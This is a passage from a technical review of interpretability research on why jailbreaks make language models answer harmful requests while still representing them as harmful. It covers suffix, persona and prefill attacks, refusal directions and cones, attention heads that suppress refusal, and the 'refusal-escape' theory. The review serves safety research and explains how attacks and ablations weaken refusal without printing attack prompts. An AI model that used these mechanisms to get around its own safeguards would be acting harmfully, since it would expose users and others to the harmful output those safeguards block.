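| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 100% | 42% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 91% | 65% | 100% | 59% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 100% | 75% | 54% | 55% |

Persuasive rewording hid the harm more often than suffixes did. This fits the ReNeLLM result, since ReNeLLM also changes how the request itself reads. The last column shows that models can also answer harmful requests without any attack, and for different reasons. Llama-2's activations nearly always represented these requests as harmful, whereas Qwen2's did so only slightly more than half the time.

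The high figures for suffixes and templates may overstate how well the model still recognises harm. Jailbreak text can look suspicious in itself, and a classifier might respond to that instead of the harmful request. Classifying harmless requests with the same suffixes and templates would show how often this happens.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their visible answer, which leaves more time between recognising harm and refusing. Weng and colleagues measured harm recognition and refusal at six positions in the output of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The harm probes stayed above chance at all six positions, but they were weaker in the middle of the reasoning and recovered just before the answer.

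The MLPs wrote only weakly to the refusal direction a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. At the start of the answer, their contribution jumped to a median of 16.8. With reasoning turned off, the median at the start of the answer was 13.9, so the model doesn't need a chain of thought to produce the jump.

Part of the jump comes from the measure. The word lists contain typical reply openings, such as "Sorry" and "Sure", which a model is unlikely to write in the middle of a sentence about the request. The score would be low there even if the activations already favoured refusal. The three alternative sets of lists gave the same timing, but they also consist of reply openings, so their agreement doesn't remove this problem.

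In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusals from the last layer's activations, then applied it at every token of a model's reasoning. On harmful requests, the predicted chance of refusal rose and then stayed high. In models with weak safety training, including two that their developers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, this probability then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers call this drop a refusal cliff.

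The score fell little or not at all in better-protected models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, and in some it rose. So in both studies, models with effective safety training have a strong refusal signal at the start of the answer. The results differ for the reasoning before the answer, where the probe's score is high and the word-list score is low.

The probe may partly be detecting harm rather than refusal. Its examples of refusal came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and its examples of normal answers came from everyday conversations, so "refused" and "harmful" are almost the same label in these data, as they were for the refusal direction. A high score during the reasoning could therefore mean that the model has recognised the harm but does not yet favour a refusal. In that case the studies would also agree about the reasoning, and the cliff would be a fall in the harm signal, or in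 a mixture of harm and refusal. Testing the probe on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses would help distinguish these explanations.

The probe's score drops sharply at the fixed tokens that close the chain of thought, so the cause must come from earlier text through attention. Yin, Leong and colleagues applied the probe to each attention head's output separately and found a few heads, mostly in deeper layers, that strongly lowered the score.

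Removing about 3% of the attention heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10% in poorly protected models. Before the removal, the two DeepSeek-R1 models gave harmful answers to 31 to 32% of requests in JailbreakBench, a set of plain harmful requests. The change in the replies is better evidence than a higher probe score would be, because the researchers chose heads that lowered that score. To interpret the change fully, we would also need to know whether models without these heads refuse more harmless requests.

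These heads suppress refusal, so they could be part of a path that competes with the MLP writing that Weng and colleagues describe, which promotes it. The cliff study did not examine MLPs, so it doesn't show whether they also contribute to the fall. In the same study, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once shrank the cliff and led to more refusals, so something in the longer reasoning seems to contribute to the suppression.

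### Replies begun in advance

Starting the model's reply for it leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, so this completely separates recognition of harm from refusal. Kwon tested this at a larger scale with 40 harmful requests on Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavy safety training. Refusals fell from 100% to 15%, so the model answered 34 of the requests. For those 34, a harm probe on the prompt gave an average score of 0.96 out of 1.

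The harm reading was bound to survive the attack, but its high value on requests that the model went on to answer is informative. In four smaller models from three families, the reading averaged between 0.91 and 0.98 on answered requests.

Recognised harm still has some influence on refusal when the attack is weaker. When Kwon started the replies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with less committal words, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63 to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted the outcome no better than chance. A strong harm signal seems to make the model harder to divert from refusing, but the full attack overrides it almost every time.

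Kwon next tried to restore refusal by changing activations within the reply. With the full attack in place, adding the harm direction there restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for random directions of the same length. Adding the harm direction to just the first half of the measured stretch restored refusal on 42%, while adding it to just the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength.

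Kwon got better results with a different vector, calculated by averaging the model's activations early in its ordinary refusals and subtracting the average at the same stage of the attacked replies. Adding this vector back during the attack restored refusal for 74% of 100 new harmful requests, while a random vector of the same length restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The vector contains everything that differs between refusing and complying at that stage, including the effects of the words already written, so harm may account for only a small part of it.

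## Why can added tokens change refusal while the harmful meaning stays?

Models encode harm and refusal separately, so an attack can weaken refusal while the representation of harm remains. This separation doesn't explain why safety training fails to prevent such attacks. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It defines the small input changes that move a model towards answering while leaving its representation of harm unchanged, and examines whether training could remove all of them.

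### A path between two prompts

Chen and colleagues work with embeddings because calculus needs quantities that change continuously, and text changes by whole tokens. They write the plain harmful prompt as a matrix $X_0$, with one row per token, and the attacked version as a matrix $X_1$. Where the attacked version has extra tokens, they insert rows of zeros into $X_0$ to give both matrices the same shape. They can then define a continuous path $X(\eta)$ from $X_0$ at $\eta = 0$ to $X_1$ at $\eta = 1$.

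At each point on the path, the model's final activation has some component along a direction $Y$ that points from refusing towards answering. This component, $\Phi$, is the answer signal. Its total change is the sum of many tiny changes along the path:

$$\Phi(X_1) - \Phi(X_0) = \int_0^1 \big\langle Y,\; J(X(\eta))\,X'(\eta) \big\rangle \, d\eta$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the whole model, from input embeddings to final activations, and $X'(\eta)$ is the direction the path is moving. The angle brackets denote a dot product.

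The integral adds up changes along the path from the plain prompt to the attacked one, not from layer to layer. Each small step already includes the effect of all the layers, whereas the layer-by-layer ledger compares the two finished prompts. Suppose the answer signal is −4 for the plain prompt, −3.5 a quarter of the way along the path, 1 halfway, 2.5 at three quarters and 3 for the attacked prompt. The four stretches add 0.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5, for a total of 7, but none of these numbers indicates which layer weakened refusal.

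The total depends only on the two end points, so any other path between the same prompts would also add up to 7. But the 7 could be divided differently along that path, and the reply might flip from refusal to answer at a different point.

### What is a refusal-escape direction?

A refusal-escape direction is one in which moving the input embeddings changes the model's answer signal but, to first order, leaves its harm signal unchanged. "To first order" means that as the step in this direction gets smaller, the change in the harm signal becomes negligible relative to the size of the step.

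Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The model's harm reading is $a$, and its answer signal is $-3a + 2b$. A higher harm reading makes the model less likely to answer, but $b$ also affects the answer signal. Raising $b$ by 0.5 raises the signal by 1 without changing the harm reading. If the answer signal were $-3a$, the model would have no refusal-escape direction, because the signal could rise only if the harm reading fell.

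In general, $J(X)^\top Y$ gives the sensitivity of the answer signal to every number in the input. Let $\mathcal{U}(X)$ be the space of input directions to which the harm reading responds. Chen and colleagues remove the part of the sensitivity that lies in this space:

$$R_Y(X) = P_{\mathcal{U}(X)^\perp}\big(J(X)^\top Y\big)$$

The symbol $P_{\mathcal{U}(X)^\perp}$ stands for keeping only what is at right angles to $\mathcal{U}(X)$. In the example, the sensitivity is (−3, 2), the harm reading responds only along (1, 0), and the remainder is (0, 2). Chen and colleagues prove that an input change which preserves the harm reading to first order can affect the answer signal to first order only through its component along $R_Y$. (If several directions $Y$ separate answering from refusing, each has its own $R_Y$.)

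The space $\mathcal{U}(X)$ can differ from one input to the next. For example, if the harm reading were $a + b^2$, increasing $b$ by 0.1 would raise the reading by only 0.01 from $b = 0$, but by 0.21 from $b = 1$. A long path that kept the harm reading constant would therefore have to curve.

A real model very likely has some refusal-escape directions. With 4,096 numbers per token, a 20-token prompt has 81,920 input numbers, and for the model to have no such directions, the answer signal's sensitivity to all of them would have to lie exactly within the harm-sensitive space. The theory's practical importance depends more on how large $R_Y$ is and whether real tokens can move an input far along it.

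### Splitting the direction by source

Chen and colleagues then divide $R_Y$ among the model's operations. They carry the harm-sensitive directions forward through the model and the answer direction backward, using the same transposed matrices that Yin and colleagues used to trace refusal back through attention heads. After operation number $t$, the answer sensitivity $G_t$ has a part $A_t$ inside the harm-sensitive space $\mathcal{U}_t$ and a part $R_t$ outside it. One step back gives

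$$R_t = P_{\mathcal{U}_t^\perp}\big(J_t^\top A_{t+1}\big) + J_t^\top R_{t+1}$$

where $J_t$ is now the Jacobian of a single operation. The first term is called leakage. It is sensitivity that lies inside the harm-sensitive space after the operation but partly outside it before. The other term needs no projection, because anything at right angles to the harm-sensitive space after the operation stays at right angles to it when carried back.

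Repeating this step from the end of the model to the input expresses $R_Y$ as the sum of the leakage from every operation and a final mismatch, which is the part of $Y$ that changes in harm cannot reach at the last layer. The two-number example shows that these terms can have opposite signs. Suppose the model turns $(a, b)$ into $(a + b,\, b)$, and the answer signal is −3 times the first result plus 5 times the second, which again gives $-3a + 2b$. The final mismatch contributes +5 per unit of $b$. But $b$ also raises the first result, which responds to harm, and this leakage contributes −3 per unit of $b$. If the weight on the second result were 3 instead of 5, the two contributions would cancel and the refusal-escape direction would vanish, even though both contributions would still be nonzero.

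For a transformer, the sources fall into five groups:

| Source | How it can contribute |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Rescaling an activation can tilt a direction, so what returns from the harm-sensitive space no longer fits inside it |
| Attention | Inputs unrelated to harm can change how harm information moves between tokens |
| MLPs | Inputs unrelated to harm can change how an MLP transforms harm information at one position |
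| Residual connections | A block adds its update to the old activation, and the harm direction of the sum need not match that of either part |
| Final mismatch | The answer direction differs from the directions in which changes in harm move the final activation |

The split is an exact identity, so it holds for any choice of $Y$ and $\mathcal{U}$, even if $\mathcal{U}$ has little to do with harm. Its exactness is therefore no evidence that the sources describe what the model does with harmful requests.

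### The trade-off theorem

Chen and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, training a model to remove all refusal-escape directions would conflict with helpfulness. Their proof relies on real-analytic functions, which are smooth functions that can be written as a power series around every point. If two such functions agree on a small open patch, they agree throughout any connected region that contains the patch and on which both are defined. For instance, a polynomial that is zero between 0 and 0.1 is zero everywhere.

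The theorem has these assumptions:

- All the relevant quantities are real-analytic on one connected region of input space that contains both harmful and benign inputs.
- The contributions from normalisation, residual connections and the final mismatch don't vanish by themselves, so attention and the MLPs have to remove or offset them.
- On harmful inputs, exact removal requires one particular combined effect from attention and the MLPs, which varies with the input as a function $E_h$.
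- On benign inputs, helpful behaviour requires a particular combined effect $E_b$ from the same modules.
- $E_h$ and $E_b$ are not the same function.

No set of weights can meet both requirements exactly. If one did, the modules' combined effect would equal $E_h$ on the harmful inputs and so, by the property of real-analytic functions, on the whole region. It would also equal $E_b$ on the benign inputs. $E_h$ and $E_b$ would then agree on the benign inputs, and therefore everywhere, which contradicts the last assumption.

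The theorem depends on the word "exactly". The function $1/(1 + e^{-100x})$ is real-analytic, so it can't be exactly 0 for all $x$ below −0.5 and exactly 1 for all $x$ above 0.5. But it is only about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at −0.5, and it falls short of 1 by the same amount at 0.5. Similarly, the theorem sets no lower limit on how small a model's refusal-escape directions can become. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that practical defences may only need to bring them below some threshold.

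They also acknowledge that they don't prove the last assumption for any actual model. The requirement on benign inputs may be too strict, since a model can answer an ordinary question helpfully in many ways and $E_b$ allows only one. In a mixture-of-experts model, the functions are real-analytic only where each token keeps the same route. If a harmful and a benign prompt take different routes, the argument doesn't connect them.

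Training results suggest that the approximate trade-off can be mild. *HARC* describes a fine-tuning method that makes the harm and refusal directions activate together. The method cut average attack success more than fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B while keeping overall helpfulness about the same. The study did not measure refusal-escape directions, so it doesn't show whether they shrank.

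### Experiments on 2,500 pairs of prompts

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-3-4B and 12B against five attacks. Three were GCG, AutoDAN and ReNeLLM. The other two were GPTFuzzer, which varies existing jailbreak templates, and TAP, which uses a second language model to search through a tree of rewritten requests. For each model and attack, they collected 100 pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked one.

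To build each path, they matched the longest stretches of identical tokens in the two prompts, then paired leftover tokens that had similar embeddings, and filled the remaining gaps with zero vectors. Each path was a straight line, so 5% of the way along, an added token had 5% of its embedding. For $Y$, they took the difference between the two prompts' scores for the first token of the reply and converted it into a direction in the final activation.

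The space $\mathcal{U}$ was harder to choose because it should capture the model's representation of harm. Chen and colleagues assumed that the decision to refuse a plain harmful request depends mainly on that representation. They therefore used a single direction, the answer signal's sensitivity at the plain prompt, as a stand-in for harm.

Before the placeholder positions were added, nonzero contributions from the various sources cancelled out, so the refusal-escape direction was zero. With the placeholders, all five models had a large refusal-escape direction. Every kind of source contributed to it, and the final mismatch did so most consistently.

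Along the paths, many replies stopped being refusals in the first half, and many of those did so within the first 5%. These very early flips came mainly from the Qwen3 models, while Llama and Gemma often flipped between 20% and 60% of the way. The flip points were more widely scattered on GCG paths than on the others. At four points where the answer signal was rising, nearly all of the local change lay along the refusal-escape direction. The final mismatch was again the most consistently positive source.

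Chen and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that already exist around the plain harmful prompt. They interpret the final mismatch as a side channel that affects the reply but bypasses the model's interpretation of harm.

### How much follows from the set-up?

The value at the plain prompt is zero by construction, because the stand-in for harm is the answer sensitivity itself, and removing one from the other leaves nothing. Chen and colleagues say this, but the choice of stand-in also affects the results that follow.

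The stand-in was extended to the longer prompt by setting it to zero at the added positions. Any influence an added token has on the answer signal therefore counts as escape, whether or not the token changes the reading of harm. Added text nearly always influences a model's next word, so harmless additions would also produce a nonzero direction.

For GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, the same choice also fixes the ratio, meaning the share of the local change that lies along the refusal-escape direction. These attacks kept the original request and put text around it, so only the added positions change along the path. Suppose four numbers represent a prompt, the first two from the request and the last two from an added token. If the path moves along (0, 0, 1, 2) and the answer sensitivity is (5, −3, 2, 1), the local change is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The stand-in for harm is zero in the last two places,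 so removing it from the sensitivity doesn't change the sensitivity there. The refusal-escape direction therefore accounts for all 4, and the ratio has to be 1. TAP and ReNeLLM rewrite the request itself, so their ratios could have differed from 1 and are more informative.

The final mismatch may also look important partly because the stand-in has only one dimension. By the last layer, that direction has spread over the activations at many token positions, while $Y$ concerns only the final position. If the cosine between the stand-in and $Y$ were 0.2, the part of $Y$ orthogonal to the stand-in would have 98% of $Y$'s length. Nearly everything that affects the reply would then count as a mismatch between harm and refusal, including any harm information that the single direction doesn't capture.

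The overall rise in the answer signal also does not show that $Y$ captures refusal. $Y$ comes from the difference between the two prompts' own scores, so the signal must rise from one prompt to the other whenever those scores differ. The same calculation on two recipes would give a positive total. If an attack asks for a reply written as computer code, $Y$ will include the difference between opening with code and opening with prose.

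### What does the first 5% of a path contain?

A flip within the first 5% suggests that a tiny change was enough, but normalisation makes the change larger than it looks. The models' first operation on an embedding $z$ of $d$ numbers is to divide it by

$$\rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert z \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For an ordinary embedding, shrinking $z$ shrinks $\rho$ almost in proportion, and the result hardly changes. Suppose the numbers in an added token's embedding have a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.02 and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, both made-up values:

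| Progress along the path | Typical size of the embedding's numbers | Typical size after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.004 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At 5% of the path, the first attention module would already receive the added token at 71% of its full strength. The embedding in the residual stream would still be small, so the position wouldn't behave exactly like one with the complete token. Even so, an early flip may mean most of the attack had already taken effect. How early this happens depends on $\varepsilon$ and the size of the embeddings, which could explain some of the differences between models.

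The refusal-escape direction may also be large partly because the placeholders are zeros. At a row of zeros, $\rho$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so with these values the first normalisation multiplies a small change by 1,000. For an ordinary token of the size in the table, the factor is about 50. Measuring sensitivity at positions that hold neutral words would show how much the zeros contribute to the large sensitivity at the placeholder positions.

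To count flips, Chen and colleagues used another model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, as the judge and counted any reply it didn't classify as a refusal as a successful jailbreak, so a confused or off-topic reply could be counted as one. That risk is greater partway along a path, where the input corresponds to no real text, than for a finished jailbreak prompt.

Models may treat such inputs as meaningful rather than as noise. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) found that several models give a meaning to an embedding partway between two tokens, and that this meaning can differ from that of either token. When they scaled down how much the repeated word "apple" counts in the attention calculation, Llama-3-8B's answer to how many fruits a sentence mentioned fell from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1.

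The model can therefore behave in an orderly way at intermediate points, but this weakens the assumption that the harmful meaning stays the same along the path. When an attack rewrites the request, intermediate points on the straight line mix each original token with its replacement, and the mixture might mean something harmless. If the model answers at such a point, that doesn't show it failed to refuse a harmful request. Attackers also can't use these points directly, because a text prompt can contain only whole tokens.

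### Does the harmful meaning stay?

None of these experiments measured the model's reading of harm separately from its tendency to answer. *HARC* did so for three other sets of successful jailbreaks, by projecting activations onto a harm direction and a refusal direction. In layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the results differed by type of attack:

| Attack | Harm signal on the prompt | Refusal signal on the prompt |
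|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | Stays high | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Suppressed | Stays active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only DAN clearly changes refusal while the model still represents the prompt as harmful. PAIR also conflicts with the simpler account that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal signal, because its prompts succeeded even though the signal stayed active in that layer.

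"Meaning" here can refer to what a request asks for or to its harmfulness. A model that writes a usable answer to a disguised request must have understood what the request asked for, but it may not have represented the request as harmful. Chen and colleagues' theory requires the model's interpretation to remain consistent with the attacker's harmful aim, but their proxy for harm can't distinguish understanding the task from recognising the danger.

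A direct test would build $\mathcal{U}$ from an independent measure of harm, such as a probe trained on both refused and answered requests, and follow that measure along the path. Chen and colleagues propose more independent measures, comparisons with failed attacks and harmless changes to prompts, and experiments that suppress refusal-escape directions to see whether fewer attacks succeed. Without the suppression experiments, their measurements show how sensitive the models are to added tokens, but not whether successful attacks depend on these directions.

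## Is one direction enough to describe what is lost?

Most measurements so far reduce refusal to one number per layer, the projection onto a single direction. A single direction is easy to compute and lets researchers divide a loss exactly among the layers. Erasing or adding it also changed refusals in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

Those experiments show that one direction is enough to control refusal. Refusal could still depend on other things too, so an attack could weaken it by changing something the projection doesn't measure.

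### A loss that the projection misses

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever they add up to more than 5:

| Input | Activation | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless request | (0, 3) | 3 | Answers |
| Average harmful request | (4, 3) | 7 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, first coordinate erased | (0, 3) | 3 | Answers |
| Harmless request, 4 added to first coordinate | (4, 3) | 7 | Refuses |
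| Attacked harmful request | (4, 0) | 4 | Answers |

Harmful and harmless requests differ on average only in the first coordinate, so subtracting the averages gives (1, 0) as the refusal direction. It passes the usual tests, since erasing it stops refusal and adding it causes refusal. But the attack changes only the second coordinate. The projection onto the refusal direction stays at 4, and the cosine with it rises from 0.8 to 1. The projection is already at its usual value for harmful requests, so resetting it would not stop the attack.

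The reset that Yu and colleagues tried blocked most of their attacks, so those attacks can't have worked only in this way. The PAIR prompts in the *HARC* study are better candidates, because they succeeded while the refusal signal in a late layer stayed active.

### Refusals of different kinds

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests that lack necessary details, and tasks that a language model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

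When the researchers added one of these directions strongly enough, the model usually refused almost everything, harmful or not. They conclude that the directions act as a single control knob, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model words its refusal. But refusal rates near 100% make differences between the directions hard to detect. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception, leaving Qwen-7B's refusal rates at about 50%, where they had been without intervention.

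Erasing the directions revealed larger differences. The researchers counted how many refusals of harmful requests disappeared on a shared set of test prompts:

| Source of the erased direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture still yields a single direction, so one direction can account for most refusals if it is derived from varied enough prompts. The exact percentages need some caution, because the paper's text reports that erasing the safety direction made safety-related refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma.

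### What safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the directions in which safety training changes a model's activations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further to refuse known jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness score of its replies to such prompts from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they fitted a matrix $W$ that maps activations before this training to activations after it. They split the change, $W - I$, into perpendicular directions and ranked them by how much of the change each explained.

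With ordinary supervised training, a single direction explained nearly all the change in each of the first ten layers. More directions mattered further up, with a peak around layer 20. The top-ranked direction, which Pan and colleagues call dominant, predicted refusals accurately in later layers and responded mainly to harmful subject matter. Several smaller directions responded instead to typical features of jailbreak prompts. The researchers estimated how much each direction in layer 14 contributed to the dominant direction in layer 25:

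| Direction in layer 14 | What it responds to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Harmful subjects | 0.517 |
| Second | Fictional or hypothetical framing | −0.108 |
| Fifth | Mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-play prompts | 0.094 |
| Sixth | Demands for an agreeable opening, in imagined scenarios | 0.086 |

Fictional framing seems to reduce activation along the dominant direction, while role-play wording increases it, probably because training led the model to associate such wording with harmful requests. These contributions are small, and the evidence for them comes from tracing relevance backwards through the model rather than from intervening on it.

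Interventions give better evidence that the smaller directions matter. When the researchers removed the sixth direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other attacks. Suppressing most of the smaller directions together also reduced refusals, even though the projection onto the dominant direction moved away from the values for benign prompts. It should have moved towards those values if only the dominant direction mattered. One explanation for this shift is that such a large edit puts the activation outside its normal range, where the projection no longer has its usual meaning.

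As expected, when a second language model reworded jailbreaks to avoid the words that had triggered refusal, refusals fell and the projection moved towards the values it takes on benign prompts.

These directions may be specific to a model that has just learned to refuse jailbreaks. The method also misses features that the model already had, such as its recognition of toxic content, because training didn't need to change them. The calculation forces the directions to be perpendicular, but the model's own features may not be.

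### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that control refusal. They used criteria similar to those Arditi and colleagues used to choose among candidates, but also required that adding more of the direction make refusal more likely.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions, called refusal cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every combination

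$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one and at least one weight $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The weights can't be negative, because reversing a direction that promotes refusal would work against it.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. However, cones with more dimensions contained more directions that hardly worked. Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, performance held up better in the larger models as the number of dimensions grew. One possible reason is that the larger models' activations have more room for separate directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the largest model and 1,536 in the smallest.

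A model with only one refusal mechanism can still have a cone of refusal directions. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction $w$, and five mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of about 0.45 with it. Adding any of the five also adds some of $w$, so all five cause refusals. But erasing one of them removes only $0.45^2$, or about 20%, of the component along $w$, which often wouldn't be enough to stop a refusal. The erasure results are therefore better evidence for several mechanisms than the addition results are.

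### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular unit vectors, erasing $v$ from an activation $x$ does not change the projection $r \cdot x$ at that layer. But the next layer computes its update from the whole activation, so erasing $v$ can change how much that layer adds along $r$. The middle term of the layer-by-layer recursion describes the same kind of conversion from one direction to another.

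Suppose a layer receives the activation (4, 2) and adds half of the first coordinate to the second, which gives (4, 4). If someone erases the first coordinate beforehand, the layer receives (0, 2) and returns it unchanged. The second coordinate ends at 2 instead of 4, although the erasure changed only the first coordinate directly.

In Gemma 2 2B and other models, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-of-averages direction. Erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

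They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if erasing one doesn't change the activation's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They still found several directions that met this condition and whose erasure stopped refusals more often than erasing random vectors, although each additional direction tended to work less well. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several independent directions at once removed more refusals than erasing one, and erasing four or more removed more than erasing the difference of averages. Combining differences of averages from several layers didn't produce a similar gain.

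That contrast is good evidence for more than one mechanism. The search may still have missed some, because the researchers trained every direction on the same example replies. They produced those replies by adding or erasing the usual refusal direction, so the new directions were trained to reproduce its effects. The researchers also enforced independence only at the last token, so the directions may interact at other positions.

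### Other ways to find several directions

*SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) also reports that erasing several directions suppresses refusal more effectively than erasing one. *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) compares the difference of averages with iterative nullspace projection on five open-weight chat models. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removes the direction the classifier relied on, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats.

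Removing the resulting directions left the activations between the harmful and harmless groups, while flipping the activations across the classifiers' boundaries put them in the opposite group. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models may encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. But these positions may partly follow from the method. If harmful requests average 3 along a direction and harmless ones average −3, removing that component from the harmful requests gives 0 and reversing it gives −3, regardless of how the model uses these values.

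It is also unclear how the sets of directions found by different methods relate to one another. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) leaves this question to further work.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

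Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its strength on this input, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce the activation accurately while setting most strengths to zero. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. But a single feature is often easier to interpret than an arbitrary direction.

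Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the ten features closest to the refusal direction in each layer, then kept the 20 from all layers combined that most affected the first word of the reply. They repeated this for seven categories of harm, such as violence. They classed the features that appeared in every category (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features and the others as harm features.

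Suppressing the harm features lowered the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets 100 times larger lowered them by 5% and 19%. Harm features therefore help activate refusal features, which fits the two-step account of recognition and refusal. But the labels are imperfect, because a feature for harm in general would appear in every category and be mislabeled as a refusal feature.

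Yeo and colleagues then studied harmful requests in disguised wording. They had another model restore each request to plain wording, kept those that their model then refused, and measured how much weaker the features were in the disguised version:

| Model | Features | Fall in successful attacks | Fall in failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
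| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

Many of the studies described earlier measured only successful attacks, so the comparison with failed ones is useful. In both models, refusal features fell about four times as much when an attack succeeded as when it failed. For harm features, the ratio was less than two in Gemma and about two in Llama. Success is therefore associated mainly with a loss of refusal features, although this comparison doesn't show whether that loss caused the success.

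They also added readable suffixes to harmful requests one token at a time and measured the refusal features on the closing chat markers. The complete suffixes lowered these features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. The decline could be sudden. In one Gemma example, a single word presenting the request as fiction produced a large drop.

After that word, suppressing the harm features as well had much less additional effect. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the word affects refusal features much as a loss of harm features would. But the effect would shrink even if the two interventions worked through different mechanisms, because once a suffix has removed most of the refusal signal, a second intervention has little left to remove.

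The study divides the usual refusal direction into smaller parts, but it considered only features close to that direction, so it can't show what lies far from it. The autoencoders were also trained on base models, and their features may fit chat models less well.

### Features that an attack keeps silent

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked at features that stay inactive, which on any given prompt is about 99% of them. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt drives it, or because other features hold it down. They used transcoders, which split an MLP's computation into features in the same way that a sparse autoencoder splits an activation. The suppression on a feature $f$ is

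$$\gamma_f = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\, a_s$$

where the sum covers the active features $s$ whose outputs push against $f$. The average strength of such a feature is $a_s$, and $w_{s \to f}$ is how strongly one unit of it pushes.

Swain and Dutta selected 50 candidate safety features in each of five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Setting a single feature to zero turned refusals into harmful answers in up to 82.5% of trials. They then used PAIR to rewrite refused requests into successful jailbreaks. In these jailbreaks, the suppression acting on the highest-ranked features rose two- to fourfold, and the features' activation fell by up to 80%.

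Strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt also weakened the safety features and led to more harmful answers. Strengthening random features had no such effect. An attack might therefore work by activating features for harmless things, such as storytelling, that suppress the features promoting refusal. A projection can show the resulting loss but not which features caused it.

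The 82.5% and 80% figures are maxima, so typical effects may be much smaller. The ranking is also flawed because it can place a feature high even when the feature is driven and suppressed less than average. It measures how strongly the prompt drives a feature and how strongly the feature is suppressed, both relative to the average feature, then multiplies these two values by the effect of switching the feature off. Two below-average values are both negative, so their product is positive.

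### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

A direction can also look important in an experiment even though the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching part of an activation can change the output as if it had changed a particular feature, when the effect actually comes through a "dormant parallel pathway".

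Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but later layers would produce a refusal if it rose above 1. The model's normal refusals depend on something other than these two coordinates.

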